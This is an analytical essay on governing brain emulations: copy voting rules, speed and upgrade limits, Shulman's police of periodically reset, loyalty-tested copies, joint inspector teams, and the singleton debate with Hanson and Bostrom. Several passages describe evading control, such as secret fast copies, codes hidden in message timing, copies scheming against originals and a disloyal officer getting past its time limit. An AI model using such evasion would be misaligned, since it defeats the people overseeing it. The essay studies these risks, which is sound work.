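Dearnaley argues that emulations must have a vote because they want what humans want and would be just as upset at being second-class citizens. He adds that people who planned to be scanned would campaign for emulations' rights while still alive. He therefore thinks society must either prevent uploading or give emulations rights as close to human rights as possible.

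His rule removes the reason to make copies just before an election, but it disadvantages copies that have lived apart. At 1,000 times human speed, two copies of Vera could in about eighteen days spend fifty subjective years in different jobs, with different friends. Each would still have only a 1,683rd of a vote if the family were as large as her trade could support. In his published debate with Hughes, Hanson leaned towards treating copies separately because they would diverge quickly. Hughes agreed, except where one consciousness was spread across many closely linked copies.

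Schwitzgebel describes a mind that splits into a thousand copies on Tuesday, merges on Wednesday and splits again on Thursday, when 200 of the copies leave to lead separate lives. If every copy has a vote, the mind can split to get more votes for its candidate. If all the copies share one vote, the 200 must either accept almost no representation or merge again, and merging might be like a death sentence for them.

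If Hanson is right that a few dozen people could supply billions of copies, the rule would be extremely unfair, because those copies would share a few dozen votes while humans had billions. It would protect human property very well as long as emulations obeyed the law. But Dearnaley told a reader that advanced societies need to be fairly equal, because even a few angry people with technical skills can do great damage. His rule could leave most of the world's skilled workers with almost no vote. The reader suggested switching off troublemakers or copying them less often. That would make the emulations less dangerous, but they would be almost as angry.

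Dearnaley leaves open how a family should divide its vote. If the copies hold an internal election, any of them can swing it by making more copies of itself. One dissenting Vera could outvote her 1,682 relatives by making 1,682 copies of herself for an hour, at a cost of about $960. A suggestion in *Ideas wanted*, a forum thread started for research at the Future of Humanity Institute, avoids this by dividing a mind's voting power each time it makes a copy. However, if the original Vera made only one copy, she would keep half the family's vote, while that copy and its 1,681 descendants would share the other half.

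Dearnaley would also have the copies share one set of rights and count as one unit of moral worth. Sharing makes sense for a welfare payment, which they can divide, but much less sense for protection from torture. If the 1,683 Veras counted as one person, torturing one would count only 1/1,683 as much as torturing Ben, although it would hurt her just as much. A government could adopt the voting rule and still fully protect every copy.

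The rule leaves some ways to gain votes. If the law restored the votes of the dead, a party could pay to scan frozen bodies. An employer that controlled a family's computers could also decide which member cast the family's vote, or control what news they all saw.

### Waiting periods and faster voters

Another proposal in *Ideas wanted* would make copies wait before they could vote, much as children do. This would stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging just after it. But a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would complete a wait of eighteen subjective years in less than a week, and if it had a job, it would pay for its own upkeep in the meantime. A wait of eighteen calendar years would last 18,000 subjective years for the same copy, far longer than most emulations' careers.

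A government could instead require a copy to differ from its relatives before it votes. One reader thought this rule would be too easy to cheat. Vera could give each copy a different favourite colour and taste in music while leaving its politics unchanged. The government could require political differences, but another reader pointed out that it would then hardly differ from a government that set policy itself without a vote.

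Someone else in the thread asked whether an emulation running ten times faster should have ten votes, since a four-year term would feel like forty years to it. The point about terms is fair, but another reader replied that if emulations can buy speed, the rule gives more power to the rich. In the town, Vera could win under this rule without making any copies, by running at 1,100 times human speed for an hour, for about the same $630.

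### A chamber for bodies

Hanson asked whether a copy family is one very rich individual or a vast number of very poor ones. In response, Hughes tentatively suggested a legislature with two chambers, one based on personalities and the other on bodies. The table compares the voting rules in Vera's town after she has made her copies, assuming that each family counts as one personality and each running copy as one body.

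| Rule | Humans | Other emulations | Vera's family |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per running mind | 1,000 | 99 | 1,100 |
| 15% of a vote per emulation | 1,000 | 15 | 165 |
| One vote per original | 1,000 | 99 | 1 |
| Two chambers: personalities | 1,000 | 99 | 1 |
| Two chambers: bodies | 1,000 | 99 | 1,100 |

If a law must pass both chambers, Vera can't seize the savings of Ana, who lives on her investments, because humans control the chamber of personalities. Humans can't tax Vera's copies either, because she controls the chamber of bodies. Each side has a veto, so the laws already in force when copying begins would matter a great deal. Vera couldn't repeal laws that protect property and limit copying, and humans couldn't stop unlimited copying if the law already allowed it.

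Two chambers treat diverged copies better than Dearnaley's rule does, since each copy has a full vote in at least one chamber. But they also leave more reason to cheat, because anyone who can afford enough copies can still gain a veto. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a body, since many emulations would have none and one computer could run several minds by switching rapidly between them. The novelist David Brin, commenting on the debate, liked the suggestion and imagined a legislature with many houses to represent different kinds of people. Each extra house with a veto would add another way to block a law.

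### Votes for illegal copies

One of Bostrom and Shulman's principles is that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. But they allow the law to treat such minds differently for practical reasons. For example, the law might limit the political power of copies from illegal mass replication, so that people have less reason to make them. Bostrom and Shulman don't propose a complete voting system.

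In Vera's election, this would deny her 1,099 copies full votes if she had made them illegally, but legal copies would keep theirs. It is fairer to legal copies than Dearnaley's rule, but if pirates stole Vera's file and ran it a million times, each copy would lose political power because of a crime committed against it. Illegal copies would also have less reason to come forward, and the government would have to decide how many legal copies to allow.

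A reader in *Ideas wanted* objected that under licensing, either most copies would be unlicensed and have no vote, or the government would have to repress an illegal underworld, because any copy it failed to prevent would be entitled to full rights. Another proposed that anyone who makes an illegal copy should have their property and rights transferred to the copy, which would then gain by reporting the crime. But the original might not mind losing everything to a copy that shared its memories and plans, and if it made 100 copies, each one's share of the property might be too little to live on.

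Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, just as a person today is responsible for what they did last year. That could work for a reputation or a patent that all the copies use. A shared vote is harder to justify once the copies disagree about how to use it.

### Decency among rough equals

Voting protects humans only while stronger minds accept the result. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar discuss the philosopher John Rawls's conditions under which people need to cooperate on fair terms: people have roughly similar powers, so no one can dominate the rest; everyone is open to attack; and resources are scarce, but not desperately so. A mind that can copy itself and live indefinitely may not need to cooperate with people on fair terms, even if it is capable of doing so.

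Dearnaley thinks people confuse having human values with being aligned with other humans. Stalin had human desires, but that didn't help the people he ruled. Ordinary people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, but society still needs locks and police. Dearnaley defines an aligned mind as one that wants nothing for itself and stays alive only to keep helping others. He thinks even a devoted parent falls short of that standard.

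Dearnaley thinks human decency depends partly on living among rough equals who can resist or punish bad behaviour. An emulation could escape that check by running faster, copying itself, merging what its copies had learned, or upgrading its mind. This would endanger other emulations as well as humans. For example, if you raised your IQ to 1,000 and somebody with Stalin's morals reached 10,000, you would be at that person's mercy. He therefore considers uploading without aligned AI more dangerous than AI without uploading.

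His evidence is mostly the record of autocrats, and he admits that they may be a biased sample, since people who seize a country probably want power more than most people do. Parents usually treat a baby well despite having almost complete power over it, but they love the baby, and Vera might love a few dozen humans at most. Enhanced emulations could also resemble the autocrats if the most ambitious ones were the first to upgrade themselves.

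Dearnaley also considers whether virtual palaces full of virtual servants would keep dictators happy. He doubts they would, because dictators want to control other people and be admired by them. Dictators also make so many enemies that giving up power becomes dangerous, and a simulated palace would not protect them.

### Limiting speed, merging and upgrades

As one remedy, Dearnaley considers forbidding these advantages, perhaps allowing only harmless ones such as backups. A speed limit may be the most useful of these restrictions. If every emulation ran at human speed, a four-year term would last four years for everyone, and the threat of a trial in ninety days would deter Vera as much as it deters Ben. The limit would only modestly hinder work that many minds can share, since many slow emulations cost about as much to run as one fast one. It would be a much greater hindrance to work that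 one mind must do in sequence, such as a long proof.

Emulations would be strongly tempted to break a speed limit. A negotiator who secretly ran at 1,000 times human speed from Friday evening to Sunday evening would have five and a half subjective years to prepare for Monday's meeting. Inspectors would have to look inside the computer to catch this. A speed limit also wouldn't stop Vera from making copies.

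A ban on merging would stop a thousand copies from each studying for a day and then combining into one mind with 2.7 years of new learning. Upgrades are harder to define. A better memory seems to count as an upgrade, but a good education or clever software might too. Dearnaley suggests that, without a superintelligent legal system, minds can't safely share a society if their IQs differ by more than a factor of two or three. But an IQ score only shows how somebody ranks within a population, so lawmakers would need another way to measure the gap.

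Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting a mind's earlier saved states approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. Vera could save herself on Monday and try an upgrade on Tuesday. Monday's Vera could then watch the result for a subjective month, which takes about 43 minutes at 1,000 times human speed. This would protect Vera if the upgrade made her fanatically loyal to her employer and unwilling to change back. But Monday's Vera might be delighted to become ten times more powerful, so Ana would need a veto of her own to block that change.

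A government could attach conditions to an advantage instead of banning it. Dearnaley mentions loss of mental privacy, close supervision, and compulsory changes that make the emulation more aligned. He expects the compulsory changes to be harder to achieve than building an aligned AI, because they would require learning how to alter a human mind and then persuading every emulation to accept the alteration. One of his readers was more hopeful, saying that if work on aligning AI had stalled, scientists with full access to an emulated brain could probably edit it into something safer than an unfamiliar neural network. The reader admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on a humanlike mind, but would accept it to save humanity. Bradley and Saad's Emma lives under a very similar arrangement.

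Dearnaley's preferred remedy is a legal system run by an aligned superintelligence at least twice as clever as the cleverest emulation. It could catch a hidden fast copy or an illegal upgrade before the offender became too strong. Dearnaley accepts that this assumes somebody has already solved alignment. He argues that only aligned AI can solve the problem of uploading, whereas some people hope to use uploading to solve the problem of AI. If emulations come first, as in Hanson's scenario, Dearnaley's remedy won't be available when humans need it.

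### A world of competing emulations

In an online debate in 2025, a researcher who hopes to make AI safe by building it around emulations welcomed the kind of society that Dearnaley fears, saying that a world of competing emulations would be more interesting than one run by a benevolent machine god. The researcher expected most emulations to care at least a little about their originals. The plan was to start with more than ten people and perhaps eventually upload everyone. The researcher argued that if a few turned out to be evil, the others would band together against them, as people do now.

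A critic replied that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading would allow larger differences than ever. The critic argued that democratic governments behave well partly because their people could rise up against them, which emulations on a private server couldn't do. The critic wanted a plan now. The researcher agreed that people should have one, but expected them to put an enormous amount of work into it once uploading looked practical.

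Emulations themselves could do some of that work. A team running 1,000 times faster than humans could spend 1,000 subjective years on a constitution in one calendar year. Humans would then have to judge rules written by the minds those rules were supposed to restrain, with far less time to study the rules than the emulations had to write them. The plan to band together also depends on the first emulations staying roughly equal. Ten equals can probably restrain one bad member, but they may fail if that member secretly upgrades first.

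The participants also disagreed about value drift. The researcher said people usually approve of how their values have changed. Another participant thought this proved little, because people judge the change by the values they have now. Bostrom and Shulman's veto avoids that problem by asking the earlier mind. However, a mind that always obeyed its earlier self could never learn that it had been wrong.

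### Minds without an original

Limits on enhancement face a further problem if only some groups obey them. Another participant in the 2025 debate asked who would win if one company or government used only emulated humans while a rival built new minds from scratch. The rival's minds could hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for a person. They could also split and rejoin, do advanced mathematics by intuition, and write complex software at the first attempt.

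The researcher answered that governments could outlaw reckless changes to minds, or that emulations might learn to improve themselves safely with almost no loss of performance. A modest head start would then be enough. But if safety slowed growth, even a large head start might not last. Suppose emulations begin with 99 per cent of the world's output and the new minds with 1 per cent. If the new minds double their output every month and safety slows the emulations' growth by only a tenth, the new minds need about six years to catch up. If safety halves the emulations' growth, the new minds need just over a year, about as long as a small country without copying limits would need.

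The emulations could keep up by dropping the limits, but they would then lose much of what made them safer than an AI built from scratch. Vera might remember her family and still want Ana to keep her savings, but after enough upgrades, her successors might see those memories as data not worth storing.

The rule of one vote per original would also not cover the new minds, because they have no original. If lawmakers gave each of them a vote, the rival could manufacture voters, as Vera did. Lawmakers could limit this by giving votes only to new minds that take as much time and money to make as a child takes to raise. But a government that was winning the race would have little reason to spend eighteen years making each voter, and its cheaper minds could soon be doing most of the world's work without a vote.

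## Enforcement by trusted copies

Inspectors who hunt for hidden copies or illegal upgrades have to think roughly as fast as the emulations they inspect, and humans need a reason to trust them. Shulman argued in 2010 that emulations could do this job. A government would test one emulated person's loyalty far more thoroughly than anyone can test a living recruit's, then fill its police force with copies of that person.

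### One inspector, thousands of tours

Suppose a government scans the brain of Ruth, a customs inspector who has turned down bribes for thirty years. It saves the emulation's state and starts thousands of copies from it. Testers offer some copies bribes, order others to arrest an innocent man, and convince others that the government has fallen and nobody is watching. They also examine the emulation's software for signs of her loyalties. If the copies behave well, the government uses the saved state as the template for its enforcement force.

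Every copy starts with the template's loyalties, but experience would gradually change them. Shulman proposes that copies consent in advance to being deleted after a short period of work and replaced by a fresh copy of the same state. If each copy of Ruth serves for a subjective month, no officer ever has more than a month of experience beyond the Ruth who passed the tests. At 1,000 times human speed, that month takes 43 minutes of clock time, and filling one post for a calendar year takes about 12,200 copies.

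Shulman imagines a force large enough to assign one copy to each of the other residents. Vera's trade couldn't pay for that. Its 1,683 emulated lawyers have about $1.7 million a year left between them after buying hardware, and a Ruth for each would cost $8.4 million at the same $5,000 a year. One Ruth per hundred lawyers would cost each lawyer $50 a year and still allow three or four subjective days a year to examine each lawyer.

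Examining the software may not help the testers much. If Hanson's comparison with porting is right, engineers could run Ruth without knowing why she dislikes a colleague, let alone when she would betray a government. Most of the evidence would have to come from staged situations. These should work unusually well on restored copies, because a Ruth in a test has the same memories as a Ruth on duty and has never met anyone who has been tested. The government could also keep testing as long as the force existed. If it staged one tour in ten, each post would produce about 1,200 tests a year. That should quickly expose a weakness for bribes, but a convincing chance to seize the country would be much harder to stage.

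Short tours also make Ruth a worse detective. She has to pass any investigation longer than a month to her successor through written notes. After one calendar year, her template is 1,000 subjective years out of date about the people she polices. The government would have to retrain and retest her regularly, and each new version could bring back some of the drift that deletion was supposed to prevent. A gang that stole the template could also practise lying to it. Trying 10,000 hour-long lies on one fresh copy after another would take ten calendar hours, and a lie that worked would probably work on the whole force.

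### Why an officer would accept deletion

Ruth's force needs officers who won't try to escape when their 43 minutes are up. Officers this willing to sacrifice themselves would form what Shulman calls a superorganism. Shulman's 2010 talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* compares such groups to social insects and to the cells of a body.

Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would let them live this way. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. He admits that the teletransporter question is about a person's successor, whereas Ruth has to give way to another copy that won't remember her month. But an officer might also accept deletion for a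 cause. A soldier willing to die for her country might accept death a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's work.

Even a fairly selfish founder might create a family of copies devoted to one another. If Ruth expects to become two copies and cares equally about both, she will probably get what she wants only if each copy cares about the other as much as about itself. She therefore has a reason to use whatever training would make them feel that way.

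A government could ask for less devotion from its officers by retiring them. At the prices in the Slate Star Codex example, running Ruth at 1,000 times human speed costs $100,000 a year, and $10 in bonds pays for a copy's retirement at a thousandth of human speed. Retiring all 12,200 copies would cost $122,000, more than doubling the cost of the post. Lengthening each tour to a subjective year would cut the retirement bill to $10,000, but would give each copy twelve times as long to change her mind.

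### Inspectors from rival powers

Governments resist foreign inspectors partly because inspectors can spy. In the 1990s, American intelligence listened in on Saddam Hussein's security forces through equipment that UN weapons inspectors had installed in Iraq. An emulated inspector could carry out an inspection and then lose all memory of it.

Suppose Ruth's government signs an arms treaty with a rival whose police are all copies of a man called Idris. One copy of Ruth and one copy of Idris work as inspectors on a computer in the rival's territory. They run inside a program that prevents anyone from tampering with their minds, and both governments have read its code. Both inspectors see the same sensor feeds, and either can raise the alarm alone. In Shulman's design, their messages are public and too short to hide a code. The program regularly restores both inspectors to their saved states,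 which erases whatever they learned about the rival's defences. A similar team works in the territory of Ruth's government.

Neither government has to trust the other's inspector. Ruth's government relies on her to report violations, and the rival relies on the program to stop her from reporting anything else. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said more broadly that AI could be more transparent than people, so two parties could prove to each other how a system works.

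The program would have to send messages at fixed times, since an inspector who could choose when to send them could hide a code in the timing. Secret data centres are a bigger problem because the teams can only watch computers they know about. Shulman would have the teams observe and test every citizen in the world, which could expose a secret data centre because its builders would normally remember it. But a government could erase those memories by restoring the builders to an earlier state when they finished.

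Joint teams also protect only the parties that have their own inspector on the team. If both governments agreed to divide the savings of Ana, the human investor, Ruth and Idris would have no treaty violation to report. Humans would need their own inspector on every team, with a separate alarm.

### Markets and wars

Willingness to be deleted would also help a family of emulations compete for work. If a superorganism that uses fresh, short-lived copies got only 25 per cent more work from the same hardware, it could charge $4,000 for work that costs Vera $5,000 in hardware alone. She would go out of business even if she took no pay.

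The superorganism's lead could grow. It could teach a million copies by different methods, delete all but the best performer, and repeat the process with copies of that one. It could also try software changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery, though Shulman expects most of them to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. Some discoveries would work only on one family of copies, so competitors couldn't use them. A family of self-interested copies might lose the profit from such a discovery by multiplying until wages collapsed. A superorganism could keep the profit by limiting its own numbers, without needing a court to stop its members from copying themselves.

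Willingness to be deleted also matters in Shulman's example of two powers, where a surprise attack succeeds but the attacker loses 90 per cent of its inhabitants. Ordinary citizens would have good reason not to strike. But a superorganism whose population doubled monthly would regain its old size in a little over three months, and captured hardware could speed its recovery.

Backups make the difference between the two powers less clear. An ordinary emulation with a recent backup stored safely would lose very little if somebody restored her after the war, though she might still worry whether anyone would pay for the hardware. Ana has no backup. If she lived under a superorganism, her government might see little harm in a war that had a 90 per cent chance of killing her.

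### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Shulman on Overcoming Bias in 2011, arguing that shared values become harder to maintain as a group grows. The parts of a single brain agree more than the members of a family do, and a firm is more united than a nation. As parts of a large system adapt to their own surroundings, their values may change, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort. Hanson also doubted that values can be separated from the rest of a mind and shared across a large system like a small file.

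This objection is weak against a force of Ruths on short tours. Restoring Ruth copies her whole mind, so nobody has to separate her values from anything else, and no past organisation could return its staff to the way they were when it hired them. The objection is stronger once Ruth needs retraining to keep up with the people she polices. It hardly affects the joint teams, which work even if Ruth and Idris want different things.

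Hanson's second objection is about innovation. If one central mind sends out brief copies to do different jobs, there may be no easy way to merge what they learn. The mind that is best on average may be worse at each job than the best specialist. He added that evolution has long adapted people to work in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. These are good reasons to doubt that one family would take over the whole economy. A government might accept slightly less agile police officers in return for loyalty, but the criminals would be specialists. The government would probably need one Ruth trained to investigate tax fraud and another trained to investigate stolen minds, and would have to test both.

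Hanson's cheaper alternative was to rely on property, trade and contracts signed before copying, which don't require workers to be devoted to a superorganism. Families would need property rights anyway to protect them from other families, and a legal system that enforced those rights could also settle disputes within a family at little extra cost. This answers much of Shulman's argument about markets but not his argument about enforcement, because Hanson assumes a working legal system and Shulman is proposing a way to staff one. It also doesn't help two powers that can destroy each other and have no court above them.

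Hanson pointed out that even minds with identical values can coordinate badly. A thousand copies of Ruth who all want justice may still arrest different suspects. One of his readers added that the choice of shared values matters, since copies who all put their own survival first would make a poor superorganism. Hanson granted that workers copied from the same highly trained emulation would coordinate a bit better than other workers, which he thought might make organisations somewhat larger than today's, but he saw "no coordinate-by-values free lunch". Even if he is right about the size of organisations, a loyal police force could still work.

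### The case for a single authority

Shulman expects competition to give superorganisms a reason to unite. If a small gain in productivity lets a family expand enormously, and falling behind leaves it unable to pay for hardware, every family has to try risky changes to its minds. Some of those changes might cause insanity or alter what the family wants. All the families could gain from a treaty against such changes, which they could enforce through joint inspection. As more joined, the coalition would become a singleton, with no rivals outside it. Shulman thinks they would have to form it before emulations scattered into space. By then, competition might already have given the emulations quite inhuman values, so he suggests selecting and training the earliest ones with great care.

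Bostrom (2004) had already argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that only a singleton could control this kind of selection. In one of his two scenarios, uploads save money by hiring specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to make their decisions, until no conscious being is left. In the other, workers stay conscious but do only drudgery. He doesn't predict either outcome, but he sees no strong reason to rule them out.

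Bostrom considers two remedies. A government could try to stop such minds from arising, but some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up all leisure if they could, and their copies would spread. It could instead change incentives, for example by taxing the use of outside modules and subsidising minds that still enjoy humour, love and play. But a country that did this would produce less than it could, and other countries would outgrow it. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals. Bostrom concludes that only an authority without outside competitors can sustain such a policy for long. That authority could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a moral code that people enforced on each other, and it could leave most of life unregulated.

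However, Bostrom wants to protect more than the property of people alive today. He thinks that even if minds kept what they had, a shrinking share of the world's wealth would be a disaster, because the lost resources could have supported worthwhile lives. Ana might not mind her smaller share, since her fund grew a thousandfold. She needs a singleton only if property law would fail without one. Bostrom suspects it might, since much stronger minds could seize property in a coup or get governments to pass laws in their favour.

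A singleton might also rob people itself. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, warns that "All the eggs are in one basket." When a country is badly governed today, its neighbours may overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees or show its people a better way to live. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do this. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

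### The same police for any constitution

A force of Ruths could find illegal weapons, guard elections and refuse unlawful orders from a president. The same method could create what Shulman calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Dictators have always depended on people who might change their minds. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A dictator who could restore saved copies of officers could test them with a staged order, reject any who refused, and staff the army with copies of one who obeyed.

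Enforcement by trusted copies would partly freeze even a liberal constitution. Ruth might accept every lawful amendment but still understand words such as "cruel" and "reasonable" as she did on the day of her scan. A federal marshal saved in 1850 would have been legally required to return runaway slaves. If he were restored in 1870, he would accept that an amendment had freed them, but he might still believe little of what they told him.

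### Choosing and checking the first enforcers

Shulman's paper leaves open who would choose Ruth. It would probably be whoever controlled the scanner and the first large computers, and that person might prefer to use copies of himself instead. The forum post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that some people's emulations could be almost perfectly loyal to them. A president who was such a person could staff the police with his own copies, none of whom would be inclined to arrest him.

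The post also describes how this loyalty might fail. An emulation forced to work constantly without reward might scheme against its original, one run 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane, and any emulation would tend to drift. Short tours should help with drift and perhaps with insanity. They wouldn't help if Ruth decided in her first week that the job was slavery, because every later copy of her could reach the same conclusion.

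Using several originals would be safer. Suppose three families of officers each have a 1 per cent chance of hidden disloyalty, and two families must agree to any use of force. The chance that at least two are disloyal is about one in 3,400. But that assumes the risks are independent, which they wouldn't be if one politician picked all three families or if the same test missed the same fault in each.

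Humans couldn't watch the force directly. Somebody who observed one post at human speed, day and night, would see a thousandth of what happened there, and a committee that met weekly would have to catch up on 19 subjective years at each meeting. But no copy of Ruth serves for more than a month, so a longer plot would have to survive in the notes that officers leave for each other, and humans could concentrate on those.

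Humans could also ask an earlier copy of Ruth for help. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an AI system that enforces a constitution, with stored copies of the original that people can reload to check later versions. Bostrom suggested a similar overseer in 2004 for uploads that modify their own minds. Humans could run Ruth's first template on a separate computer and let her spend a subjective year reading the force's records, which would take less than nine hours of real time. She should be good at noticing officers who no longer think as she does.

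The Ruth who audits the officers wouldn't notice a fault that she shared with them. If the testers missed that Ruth will obey anybody who sounds official, the officers, their replacements and the auditor all have the same weakness, and each restoration brings it back. The resets would also erase what officers learned from their mistakes. A Ruth who realised in her third week that she was enforcing an unjust law would have less than 25 calendar minutes left to convince somebody, and her successor would start without knowing that the law was unjust.

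Humans might still be able to stop the force by refusing to start the next tour. All the officers would then be gone within 43 minutes, if the computers running them enforced the time limit. Humans would have to guard those computers themselves, because a disloyal Ruth would have up to a subjective month to find a way past the limit.
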